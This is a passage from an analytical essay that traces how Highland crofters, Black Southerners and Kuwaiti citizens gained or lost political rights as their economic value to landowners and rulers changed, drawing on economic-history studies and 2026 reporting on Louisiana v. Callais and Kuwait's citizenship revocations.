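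Debt gave landlords less freedom than Hunter's account suggests. By the end of the 1850s more than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands. Landlords were partly to blame, since many had spent the high rents of the war years on themselves. But Richards also describes landlords who tried to keep their people and failed. At Gairloch in the north-west, John Mackenzie encouraged crofters to adopt intensive Belgian methods of small-scale farming. The scheme collapsed and the estate fell into financial trouble, although his family could have at least doubled its income by bringing in sheep farmers. David Stewart of Garth, who wrote a famous defence of the old Highland society, eventually urged his own tenants to emigrate and died with his estates bankrupt.

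These two cases suggest that a landlord who ignored the market might soon have to sell his land, perhaps to somebody less scrupulous. They do not excuse the Sutherland family, who could have afforded to keep collecting lower rents. Richards also notes that other rural parts of Britain lost people faster than the Highlands did, even without clearances. Many Highlanders would therefore have left anyway as wages rose elsewhere. The landlords' decisions mainly affected how soon people left, whether they had a choice and what they received in return.

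### How crofters won security of tenure

Tenants resisted eviction from the start. In 1792 protesters in Ross-shire rounded up thousands of sheep and tried to drive them out of the county, but soldiers stopped them. At Coigach in the early 1850s crofters, with women at the front of the crowd, destroyed the eviction notices and prevented the removals. By about 1855 newspapers had made mass evictions so notorious that few landlords would risk one. The bad publicity gave tenants some protection, but they still had no legal right to stay.

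Larger protests began on Skye in 1881, when crofters on the Kilmuir estate refused to pay rent. The next year crofters at Braes, also on Skye, grazed their animals on a hill that their landlord wanted to let as a sheep farm. They fought off the officers who came to serve legal papers, and the authorities had to bring in police from outside the Highlands to make arrests. Cameron's *Poverty, Protest and Politics* attributes the importance of this "Battle of the Braes" to publicity. Newspapers in London, the Lowlands and Ireland covered it, and Gaels who had moved to the cities held meetings in support and helped found associations to campaign for land reform.

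Rural unrest in Ireland led Parliament to strengthen tenants' rights there in 1881, an example of what protest could achieve. Thirty years earlier, the official Sir John M'Neill had reported that poor Highlanders contrasted their own loyalty with Irish rebelliousness and asked whether the Queen could refuse them help after doing so much for Ireland. By 1882 respectable Highlanders were complaining that the people of Skye had begun to imitate the Irish.

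In 1883 the government appointed a royal commission under Lord Napier, which travelled through the Highlands and took evidence from crofters. In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to many more rural men across the United Kingdom. At the next general election a new Crofters' Party won five seats, according to Hebridean Connections' *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act, 1886*.

The *Crofters Holdings (Scotland) Act 1886* prevented landlords from removing crofters who met certain conditions, such as paying the rent and not letting the buildings decay. A crofter could leave the holding to a family member, or claim compensation for improvements when giving it up. A new Crofters Commission could fix a fair rent and, in some cases, add land to a croft. The Act applied in only seven counties, according to the Scottish Government's *Small landholdings in Scotland*. The Act gave cottars no security of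 tenure, and people whose families had already left got nothing back.

### Why people of little economic value gained rights

Landlords needed crofters' labour no more in 1886 than in 1850, and probably no more than in 1828. The idea that rights depend on need therefore explains the evictions fairly well but the recovery poorly. It might help explain why landlords did not resist harder. Wool prices had fallen, so a landlord gave up less by letting crofters stay than he would have in 1810. But rich men from the south were now paying to hunt deer on Highland estates, which gave landlords another reason to want empty land.

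Leverage explains more, because crofters could withhold rent and make evictions expensive to enforce, and after 1884 many could vote. But the government appointed the Napier Commission before the new voters went to the polls, so protest and publicity must have won the inquiry. The votes may have been necessary for the law that followed. The protesters of 1792 faced soldiers too, but they had no members of Parliament, no well-organised supporters in the cities and no recent Irish law to point to. High Life Highland's *The Napier Commission* also credits Gladstone's Liberal government, which was open to land reform.

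Crofters' belief in *dùthchas* also mattered. It did not prevent the evictions in Sutherland, whose owners saw the land as their private property. But it survived for well over a century after Culloden and gave crofters a definite demand, to stay on land they regarded as theirs. Richards notes that the authorities of the 1880s accepted much of this historical argument when they gave crofters exceptional rights. The custom, which landlords had broken with impunity, became a right that a court could enforce, and crofters still have security of tenure today.

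The crofters had advantages that other unneeded people might not share. They were a small minority in an industrial country that needed its workers, and those workers' importance had helped to win a wider franchise that also benefited crofters. Many crofters also earned money through fishing or seasonal work in the south, so they did not depend entirely on their landlords. Most of the cost of their new rights fell on a few hundred landowners, who had become unpopular, and very little on the taxpayer.

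## Black citizens' rights in the American South, before and after cotton was mechanised

Black Southerners won the vote after the American Civil War, lost it while landowners still depended on their labour, and regained it while machines were taking over the cotton harvest. As in the Highlands, the later gain came when employers needed people less. The earlier loss is more like the second serfdom, when landowners also depended on the labour of the people who lost their rights.

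### Voting and holding office after the war

Three amendments to the US Constitution created the new rights in law. The Thirteenth (1865) abolished slavery. The Fourteenth (1868) made almost everyone born in the country a citizen with a claim to equal protection of the laws. The Fifteenth (1870) barred the states and the federal government from denying anyone the vote because of race. By then most Black men in the South could vote, because Congress had put the region under military rule in 1867 and told the army to register them. Roughly 700,000 had registered by 1868.

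Black men voted in large numbers. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) reports that 75% of eligible Black men in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina, the only states with figures by race, voted in 1876. In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black, and across the South Black men served as sheriffs, justices of the peace and tax collectors. The Republican governments that Black voters helped to elect taxed property to pay for public schools, which the Southern states had never before accepted as their responsibility.

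Black people's right to vote had powerful supporters. The Republican Party needed Black votes to win Southern elections, and the army could protect the voters. Landowners needed Black people only as workers, and Black votes could raise property taxes, much of which landowners paid.

### How states took away the vote and left the Fifteenth Amendment in place

During the 1870s the federal government withdrew its troops from the South. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups used violence to keep Black men from voting, and the Democratic Party, which elite whites controlled, regained power throughout the region. Black men nevertheless continued to vote. Eleven Black Republicans from the South sat in Congress between 1877 and 1901, and in the 1880s the Democrats' rivals still won between a third and a half of the vote for governor. Federal prosecutors kept charging people with election fraud and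 violence into the 1890s, which worried Democratic leaders.

That protection ended in the 1890s. In 1890 Republicans in Congress proposed the Lodge bill, which would have put more federal supervisors at elections, but Democrats blocked it. In 1894 Democrats repealed the laws that had let federal officials police Southern elections. Republicans did little to stop them because they now cared more about the Northern economy and foreign policy. From 1896 Republicans also won four presidential elections in a row without the South, so they no longer needed Black Southerners' votes.

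Between 1890 and 1908, most Southern states adopted new voting rules. The Fifteenth Amendment prevented them from mentioning race in these rules, so they chose requirements that Black men were less likely to meet or that officials could apply unequally. A poll tax was at most two dollars a year, but in some states a man also had to pay for every earlier year he had missed. He often had to pay six to nine months before the election and keep the receipt. Naidu cites an estimate that a Black worker earned about $66 in 1880. Two dollars was 3% of that income, and five years of arrears would have been 15%.

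Literacy tests required a man to read, and sometimes write, a passage from a constitution, and the local registrar decided whether he had passed. Many poor whites would have failed too, so some states added grandfather clauses, which exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before Black men could.

Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. It adopted a constitution with these devices in 1898, and by 1904 fewer than 1,400 Black voters were registered. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules in 1898 because their wording did not mention race, and in 1903 it refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, saying that relief would have to come from the state or from Congress. Black citizens' right to vote lapsed in practice while the law guaranteeing it remained in force, as equal inheritance did in Korea, but Southern legislators wrote new laws to bring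 this about.

### Neighbouring counties on either side of a state border

The political scientist V. O. Key thought these laws mostly confirmed what violence and fraud had already achieved, while the historian J. Morgan Kousser argued that the laws themselves removed many voters. To test Kousser's argument, Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. The counties in each pair had similar soil, weather and crops, and probably similar racial attitudes, but one often had a poll tax or literacy test before the other because the states acted in different years. If turnout fell only in the county with the new law, the law was the likely cause.

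Each additional law reduced turnout by 8 to 12% in presidential elections and by 20 to 22% in elections for governor. These figures cover voters of all races, which is partly why they are much smaller than the fall in Louisiana's Black registration. Before the laws took effect, turnout in the affected counties had not been falling relative to neighbouring counties, which supports Kousser's argument. But intimidation probably mattered too, since Jones and colleagues later estimated large effects for both the laws and informal suppression.

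Naidu found that the number of teachers per Black child then fell by 10 to 23%, while the number per white child hardly changed. Farmland became about 3.5% more valuable per acre, even though the Black population fell by about 4%. Using a model of how land prices and migration respond to policy, he estimated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%.

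The voting results are the most reliable. As a check, Naidu also paired border counties with neighbours in their own state, under the same law, and found no false effects. The economic results are less secure. When he used all Southern counties, not just those on borders, the rise in land values was about half as large and could have been due to chance, and the Black share of the population did not fall. He thinks the border comparison is more accurate, but some Black families may have moved just across the border, which would exaggerate the difference between the two sides. The estimate for schools is also smaller and less certain after allowing for the secret ballot, which some states introduced in the same period and made voting harder for men who could not read.

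### What landowners gained from workers who could not vote

If Naidu is right about land values, landowners gained overall even after losing some of their workers. They paid less tax for Black schools and faced fewer rivals in the legislature. States also passed laws that made it harder for workers to move to another employer, and leased out convicts as forced labour. Landowners depended on Black labour throughout, which gave them a reason to want a workforce without political power.

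Demand for their labour brought Black workers who could leave some benefits, such as schooling, but not the vote. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that taking away Black people's "meager educational opportunities" would drive the best of them out of the state and make it harder to find labour. The economist Robert Margo, whom Naidu cites, found that Black parents moved to places with better schools and that this led local governments to provide some schooling to people who could not vote. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion, in which workers are treated better when they have somewhere else to go.

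### When the boll weevil ruined the cotton crop

The boll weevil, an insect that lays its eggs inside the cotton fruit, reduced the value of cotton labour decades before the crop could be harvested by machine. It entered Texas from Mexico in 1892 and had spread across most of the cotton region by the early 1920s. Its route depended mainly on wind and distance. In *When Coercive Economies Fail*, Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020) could therefore compare counties before and after it arrived, and counties that grew a lot of cotton with those that grew little.

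After the boll weevil arrived, an average county had about 0.04 fewer lynchings a year, a drop roughly equal to the mean rate for the whole period. The estimated drop was less than half as large when the researchers allowed cotton counties to follow their own trend. More Black farmers came to own their land, and fewer Black children worked. By the late 1950s, Black voter registration in a county with a typical amount of cotton was about half a percentage point higher for each additional year of exposure to the weevil. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had registration figures only from after the infestation.

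Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute these changes to migration. The infestation made Black families more willing to leave, which gave planters who wanted them to stay a reason to restrain white violence. Planters still needed workers, but each one produced less, so planters had less to gain from holding them by force, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Muller and Schrage, in *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925*, found that the same infestation increased the imprisonment of Black people in Georgia. Planters influenced whom the authorities locked up, and may have had less reason to keep workers out of prison once there was less cotton to pick. Members of Congress from the affected areas also became more hostile to civil rights, and elections there became, if anything, less competitive.

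### The cotton picker and the planters' interest in dependence

The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters had a particular reason to keep their workers without rights. Besides wages or a share of the crop, many planters offered credit, medical help and, above all, protection from violence and hostile officials. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes this as an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in return. The arrangement reduced turnover and saved planters some of the cost of supervising people across large fields.

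The contract depended on the absence of rights, as an invented example shows. Suppose a worker could earn 50 elsewhere but would give up 10 to be safe from mobs and a hostile sheriff. A planter with influence over the sheriff can hire him for 40 and a promise of protection. If the promise costs the planter 1, he saves 9 compared with paying 50. Once the courts protect everyone, the worker no longer needs the planter's protection and will not work for less than 50. A state pension or unemployment benefit would also weaken the planter's position, by giving the worker another source of help.

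On this account, planters opposed federal welfare because it would have competed with them. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) traces this opposition to the 1930s, when Southern legislators resisted the early programmes to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. Disfranchisement helped them resist. In a region with one effective party, Southern members of Congress kept their seats for decades, and because Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members, they could block bills that threatened the system. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers.

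International Harvester began producing a mechanical cotton picker commercially in 1948. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Statistical Summary of Charges for Ginning Cotton and Selected Services*, machines harvested 23% of the American crop in the 1955–56 season, 51% in 1960–61, 78% in 1964–65 and 98% in 1970–71. In the South's ten leading cotton states, the number of sharecroppers and tenants fell from about 807,000 in 1950 to 113,000 in 1970. Planters had little use for a loyal workforce once machines could do its job, and Alston and Ferrie argue that this made them content to let the government look after the poor. Southern leaders in Congress stopped blocking the welfare programmes of the 1960s.

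This argument depends on planters having stopped needing pickers, not just on pickers having found better jobs. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, tested this with data from twelve states for 1949 to 1964. Earlier research had attributed 79% of the decline in hand-picking to higher factory wages. Grove and Heinicke concluded that falling demand for pickers mattered more, chiefly because of mechanisation and federal programmes that reduced the area under cotton. Real pay for picking fell by 31%, whereas farmers would have had to raise it if pickers had mainly been leaving for better jobs.

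### Did mechanisation open the way to civil rights?

Kousser, who had studied disfranchisement, reviewed Alston and Ferrie's book for the Independent Institute and objected that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in stages in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most cotton farmers had machines. He also pointed out that nobody knows how many planters offered generous benefits, or to how many workers. If few did, the wish to pay low wages would explain planters' opposition to welfare just as well. He wanted direct evidence, such as letters from members of Congress, that planters' changing interests had changed how those members voted.

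The dates also make it hard to explain the civil rights movement by mechanisation. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, calculated when each state began to harvest more than a tenth of its cotton by machine. Mississippi reached that level in 1953, Georgia in 1960 and Alabama in 1961. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began their bus boycott in 1955, when people still picked nearly all of the state's cotton by hand.

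Alston and Ferrie's evidence is mostly about welfare, and it is harder to show that planters also dropped their opposition to civil rights. Their representatives did not, and only one of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment. At most, mechanisation made planters less determined to resist the new laws once Congress had passed them.

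Migration north probably did more to change votes in Congress. Black people who moved to Chicago or Detroit could vote there, and both parties wanted their support in close elections. The mechanical cotton picker caused only some of this movement. Large-scale migration had begun during the First World War, and Grove and Heinicke cite earlier work in which Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the machine. The economic historian Gavin Wright suggests that migration also helped bring about the machine, since wartime labour shortages encouraged its development.

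The protesters clearly affected the timing of reform. On 7 March 1965 state troopers beat people marching for the vote in Selma, Alabama, and eight days later President Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law. Organisation had also mattered in earlier generations. In *Black Mobilization After Emancipation*, Chay and Munshi (2011) found that Black Southerners acted together in politics after the Civil War, and later in moving north, only where the way people farmed allowed strong social ties to form. But the civil rights movement did not depend on plantation workers' ability to strike. Feigenbaum and colleagues recorded fewer civil rights protests where the boll weevil had damaged cotton most, and they think this was because repression had eased there.

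The Supreme Court had acted earlier, banning the white primary in 1944, four years before commercial production of the mechanical cotton picker began. White primaries were Democratic Party elections open only to white voters, and in most of the South they decided who would win office. Despite poll taxes and literacy tests, nearly 40% of Black adults in the South had registered to vote by the time Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, according to Kousser.

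The Cold War also gave the federal government a reason to oppose racial discrimination. In a 1952 brief on school segregation, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. But officials had been concerned about the country's reputation abroad since the late 1940s, so this concern cannot explain why Congress waited until 1965 to effectively protect Black citizens' right to vote.

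The evidence suggests that Northern votes, protest and court rulings won the new laws, and that mechanisation made them easier for planters to accept. But planters who had previously tried to stop workers from leaving had no reason to keep them once machines could pick the cotton. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a Southern cotton farm, remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as the time "we was told to leave the farm." Some Southern politicians accepted federal food aid only if local officials controlled it, and in many places those officials denied Black labourers food and jobs to make them leave the region. Like Estonian peasants after serfdom, Black labourers gained legal freedom but lost their place on the land.

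### What the Voting Rights Act changed

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 relied on federal officials as well as lawsuits. It suspended literacy tests in places with a record of low registration or turnout, mostly in the South, and allowed federal examiners to register voters there. These places also had to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any election rule. Section 2 of the Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting nationwide.

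In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% to 60% in two years. Wright (2013) describes the local changes that followed, including more paved roads and streetlights in Black neighbourhoods and more Black people in public jobs. This was roughly the reverse of what Naidu found after disfranchisement. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, argues that white Southerners also gained economically, and that the Voting Rights Act led to 25 years of two-party competition, with strong coalitions of Black and white voters in the Democratic Party.

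Officials who could no longer refuse Black people a ballot could still reduce the effect of their votes. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026) describes how they drew district boundaries, or had the whole city or county elect every council member, so that white majorities would win nearly every seat. In 1982 Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover practices that gave minority voters less opportunity to elect the candidates they wanted, even if nobody could prove that officials intended this.

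### Supreme Court rulings from 2013 to 2026

The Court has since removed much of the Act's protection. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, reasoning that it relied on old data. Preclearance then stopped almost everywhere, so states could change their election rules and voters had to challenge the changes afterwards. In 2021 the Court made it harder to use Section 2 against rules on how people cast their ballots. There is some dispute about how much these decisions affected turnout. *Shelby County Opened the Door to Modern-Day Poll Taxes*, an article in the commentator's newsletter Weekend Reading, cites the newsletter's own analysis and one by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, as evidence that restrictive laws have reduced voting among people of colour.

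Section 2 still applied to district maps, and in 2023 the Court upheld its use against a map in Alabama. The next major case came from Louisiana. According to the American Constitution Society's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Black people made up a third of the state's population at the 2020 census, but the legislature's map gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. Two districts would have matched their share of the population. Black voters and two organisations sued under Section 2, and the state eventually drew a second majority-Black district. Other voters, who described themselves as not African American, then challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

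On 29 April 2026 the Court ruled for them, six to three. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that the Voting Rights Act had not required the second district, so the state had no compelling reason to use race in drawing it and the map was unconstitutional.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act remains law, but commentators disagree about how much protection it still offers. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) reported that the Court stopped short of gutting the section, while NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) said the decision "all but guts" the Act. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the ruling reduced Section 2 to a ban on intentional discrimination, which the Constitution already prohibited.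 If so, voters have lost most of what Congress added in 1982. In a dissent quoted by NOTUS, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that states can now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power."

A change in the value of Black labour does not explain these rulings. Southern agriculture had stopped depending on Black workers decades before 2013, and employers had no obvious stake in the Louisiana map. Political parties had a stake because most Black voters in the South support Democrats, while Republicans control most of the region's legislatures. Party rivalry also helped motivate disfranchisement in the 1890s, when Democratic leaders feared that Black voters would join poor white farmers in the Populist Party.

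The present losses are much smaller than those of the 1890s. Louisiana's Black citizens can still register and vote, but the Callais ruling affects how many representatives they can elect. PBS Wisconsin reported at the time that the effects might be stronger in 2028 than in 2026, because most 2026 congressional candidates had already filed to run.

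## Kuwait: citizens' rights in a state that lives on oil

Kuwait's rulers once depended on taxes and loans from local merchants, who had a say in government in return. After 1946, oil brought in so much income that the ruler no longer needed his subjects' money, and he could hire foreigners to do most of the work. This differs from the American South, where a machine had replaced the workers. Kuwaiti citizens nevertheless gained an elected parliament in 1963 and kept it, with two long interruptions, until the emir suspended it in 2024. He has since withdrawn citizenship from more than 70,000 people.

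### Merchants who could sail away

Before oil, Kuwait was a port of traders and pearl divers with hardly any farmland. The political scientist Jill Crystal, in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), describes how the ruling Al-Sabah family depended on the merchants for customs duties, taxes on pearling and loans. The merchants could also leave. When the ruler Mubarak imposed new burdens around 1910, some of the richest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain. Unlike Baltic lords, who could recover a runaway peasant from the next estate, Mubarak could not force the merchants to return, so he had to give way to get them back.

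In 1938 the heads of about 150 leading families elected a 14-member council, which took over much of the government. The ruler, Ahmad al-Jabir, dissolved it six months later, after it tried to gain control of the oil company's payments. He had been receiving these since signing a concession in 1934, years before Kuwait exported any oil, so he already had some income that did not come from the merchants.

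Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, and the revenue soon became enormous. If merchants supply 80 of a ruler's income of 100, he can't fund most of his government without them. If oil then adds 900, the merchants' 80 is only 8% of his income, and he can govern without them. In Crystal's account, Kuwait's rulers chose to buy the merchants off. The state paid inflated prices for their land and gave them contracts, and the ruling family largely kept out of their businesses. In return, the merchants gave up most of their claim to share in decisions.

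Kuwait's merchants are an unusually clear example of people losing influence after its economic foundation disappeared, though only a small elite had held it, and more by custom than by law. The merchants would have had less to offer a ruler even without oil, because Japanese cultured pearls and the Depression had ruined the pearl trade in the 1930s.

### What makes a state a rentier state

In a typical year before the 2026 war, oil supplied around 90% of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. Kuwait has no personal income tax, and roughly four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state.

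The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi gave the standard definition of such a state in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). Rent, in his sense, is income from owning a scarce resource, as opposed to a reward for work or risk. He set four conditions:

1. Rent predominates in the economy. No economy lives on rent alone, so this is a matter of degree.
2. The rent comes from outside the country.
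3. Only a few people are engaged in producing the rent, and most are involved only in distributing or spending it.
4. The government is the main recipient.

Rent from inside the country does not qualify, because somebody there has to produce the wealth that pays it. A Bohemian landlord lived on rent, but it came out of his serfs' work, and without them he would have had nothing. Nor is it enough for the money to come from abroad. A country that lives by exporting cars depends on foreign buyers, but it also depends on the many people who make the cars. (Whether a state living on taxes from AI companies would meet these conditions is less obvious.)

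The political argument built on this definition reverses the slogan "no taxation without representation". Because a government that lives on foreign rent doesn't need taxes, it doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers and can instead hand out money and ask for obedience. In an extreme example, Kuwait's government fled abroad during the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91 and for seven months controlled neither its territory nor its oil wells, yet it could support itself and many exiled citizens from the country's foreign investments.

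Kuwait still needs labour, but it can get most of it from abroad. Non-nationals held 78% of all jobs in 2024, according to the UN special rapporteur Reem Alsalem's *Visit to Kuwait* (2026). Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. One UN expert was concerned that a new law prevents migrants from changing jobs without the employer's initial approval, according to UN Geneva's hearing summary, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait's* (2026). Since July 2025, migrants have needed an employer's permission to leave the country. Kuwait accepted a recommendation to repeal *kafala*, as Human Rights Watch (2025) noted, but the UN committee found it still in use the following August.

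In Kuwait, the people who do most of the work have the fewest rights, which is a further reason to doubt that being needed protects people. Employers benefit from preventing migrants from leaving, as eastern European lords did with their serfs, and they can recruit replacements from a large pool of workers in Asia. Citizens' better treatment must rest on something other than the value of their labour.

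### A parliament created after the oil

Kuwait acquired a parliament sixteen years after it began exporting oil, which suggests that oil income does not simply prevent political rights. Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014), attributes the parliament largely to Iraq, which claimed Kuwait as soon as the country became independent from Britain in 1961. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, needed support at home and recognition abroad. He also had a precedent in the merchants' council of 1938, over which he had presided.

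Under the constitution of 1962, the emir chose the prime minister and cabinet, but voters elected a National Assembly that could reject laws and remove individual ministers. It also had to confirm the emir's choice of heir. In 2006 the assembly even voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. The other Gulf monarchies have also lived on oil and gas, but *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament* (Noh, 2024) points out that their citizens have no comparable rights.

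Many people in Kuwait never shared in these rights. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how the law separated "Kuwaitis by origin", whose families had settled before 1920, from naturalised citizens. A naturalised man had to wait 20 years to vote and could never stand for election, and the drafters decided to bar his children as well. One minister was willing to give newcomers equality in trade and education, but not to hand them "our necks so that they govern us". Women could not vote. The Bidoon had no citizenship, often because their nomadic families had no papers to prove where they had lived.

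Members of the ruling family soon began to manipulate these categories. Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted to become crown prince and needed votes in the assembly, had large numbers of Bedouin registered as citizens by origin. Crystal, cited in New Lines Magazine, found that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. The current government uses such irregularities to justify revoking citizenship.

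Kuwait's emirs suspended parliament twice in this period, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Oil income does not explain the timing well, since the first suspension followed a huge rise in the oil price and the second came in the year the price collapsed. New Lines Magazine attributes the first suspension to a struggle over the succession.

The Iraqi invasion helped bring parliament back. Afterwards, leading members of the ruling family concluded that a wider electorate would improve Kuwait's standing abroad and give them democratic legitimacy if another crisis came. They had the money to pay for a government in exile, but they had needed foreign armies to recover the country. In 1994 the assembly reclassified the children of naturalised citizens as Kuwaitis by origin, which let them vote and stand for election.

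Women waited longer for political rights, and the assembly was a greater obstacle than the emir. In 1999, while the assembly was dissolved pending an election, he decreed that women could vote and stand for office. The new assembly, which only men had elected, rejected the decree later that year. It passed the reform in May 2005, by 35 votes to 23, after years of campaigning by women's groups and pressure from the government. Women gained these rights even though the ruler did not need their taxes or labour in 1999 or 2005.

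### The suspension of 2024

Parliament and the emir's cabinets quarrelled constantly after 2006. By Noh's count, emirs dissolved the assembly ten times and the Constitutional Court annulled it three times. Most of these dissolutions led to new elections, as the constitution required.

Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah became emir in December 2023. He dissolved the assembly the following February for addressing him in improper terms, according to the official notice, the Amiri Diwan's *Amiri decree dissolves Nat'l Assembly*. Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in April. He dissolved that one too on 10 May, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He promised a review of the democratic process, but International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) noted that there was no clear way to reconstitute the assembly.

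Citizens have since lost other political rights. In May 2026 the emir abolished elections to the Municipal Council, where voters had chosen 10 of the 16 members, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens denied right to elect Representatives to Municipal Council* (2026). In August he barred naturalised citizens from voting for any future parliament. Until then they could vote after 30 years, according to GMA News' *Kuwait strips naturalized citizens of voting rights*. Their descendants now count as naturalised too, so the exclusion is hereditary, as it was before the 1994 reform.

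### How many people have lost their citizenship

The first withdrawals of citizenship under the new emir, in March 2024, affected eleven people. The numbers began to rise rapidly only in October, five months after he closed the assembly. There is no official total. The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of all citizens. Later decrees have added more than 2,400, so the total is probably above 73,000. These decrees covered more than 2,000 people in June (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), 415 in October (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues*, 2026) and, most recently, 33 on 6 December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

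Some reports still give a figure of 50,000, close to what the interior minister said in August 2025. Much higher figures also circulate. An academic who spoke anonymously to New Lines Magazine made an informed guess that 250,000 to 300,000 people, or up to one citizen in five, might be affected once wives, children and grandchildren were included.

The government says it is correcting fraud and revoking the citizenship of people who hold a second nationality, which Kuwaiti law forbids. Some files were certainly false. An investigation by New Lines Magazine describes a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received the identity of an applicant nobody could find. But according to the same investigation, most of those who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally.

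The largest group were foreign-born or stateless women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. At least 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in two months, between December 2024 and February 2025. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti, and the government cancelled grants of citizenship dating back to 1987. It also took citizenship from people it had honoured for exceptional service, including the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya. In the spring of 2026, it took citizenship from many children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers. Alsalem reports that one decree covered 2,176 of these children, all of them adults and nearly all born in Kuwait.

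Critics of the government have also lost their citizenship, even when they were Kuwaitis by origin. *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality* (Stockwood, 2026) documents a July 2026 decree against six people, five of them exiled activists. The family of another exiled activist, Fawaz Al-Kathiri, lost their citizenship after he lost his.

### Benefits and appeals

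The state has remained generous to most citizens. It still provides public jobs, free schooling and health care, help with housing and cheap electricity. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free staple foods for more than a year. Kuwait has not neglected its citizens materially, unlike the oil states to which the *intelligence curse* hypothesis compares AI-rich states. It has far more oil per citizen than more populous producers such as Nigeria.

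Those benefits depend on citizenship. Under a decree-law of April 2026, anyone who loses citizenship also loses every benefit acquired through it, according to KPMG (2026). Middle East Eye reports that women who lost theirs could no longer get many things, including schooling, state jobs, property ownership and health care. One mother, who had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives, told New Lines Magazine that she feared she could not pay her rent.

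The government has softened some of the effects. It told the UN committee that it still provides basic services to people who cannot recover an earlier nationality. Alsalem confirmed that the government gave affected women a special residence status, some civil rights and temporary passports, but found that it applied these measures sporadically.

People cannot challenge the decisions in court, because the decree-law of 2026 classifies every decision about nationality as an act of sovereignty, which judges may not review. Il Sole 24 Ore calls this a sharp break, because appeals could previously go as far as the Court of Cassation. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) describes more continuity, since Kuwaiti courts had long treated citizenship as a matter for the state. The only remaining recourse is a grievance committee that the government set up in 2025, and Alsalem reports legitimate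 doubts about its independence.

### What oil can and cannot explain

The state's dependence on oil did not change in 2024, so it cannot explain why the withdrawals began then. The ruler changed, and so did official ideas about who was a real Kuwaiti. For years a movement of families with founding citizenship had accused Bedouin and naturalised citizens of being impostors. The new emir adopted much of its language, and in March 2025 he prayed for the country's return to its native people, free of "impurities". This sequence supports the explanation that rights depend on belief.

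It also fits the prediction that someone who wants to remove a right will first attack whatever defends it. Bedouin, who make up most naturalised Kuwaitis, had become the core of the opposition in parliament. In 2016 some members proposed letting judges decide on withdrawals of citizenship, but lobbying defeated the proposal. When the mass withdrawals began, there was no longer an assembly where it could be proposed again.

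Oil may help to explain why resistance was so weak. People who pay no income tax cannot withhold it, and those who depend on the state for a salary and a house risk a lot by objecting. But fear is a simpler explanation for much of the silence. A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that the authorities immediately silence anyone who speaks up. Each citizen is also a cost to a state that lives on oil. If a government divides a fixed sum equally and strikes 5% of people off the list, it can pay everyone else about 5% more, whereas a lord who expelled 5% of his serfs lost their labour. Some in the nativist movement accused outsiders of seizing Kuwait's wealth. But the interior minister has mostly spoken of lineage and fraud, and those affected reportedly include a billionaire, who is very unlikely to have been a burden on the budget.

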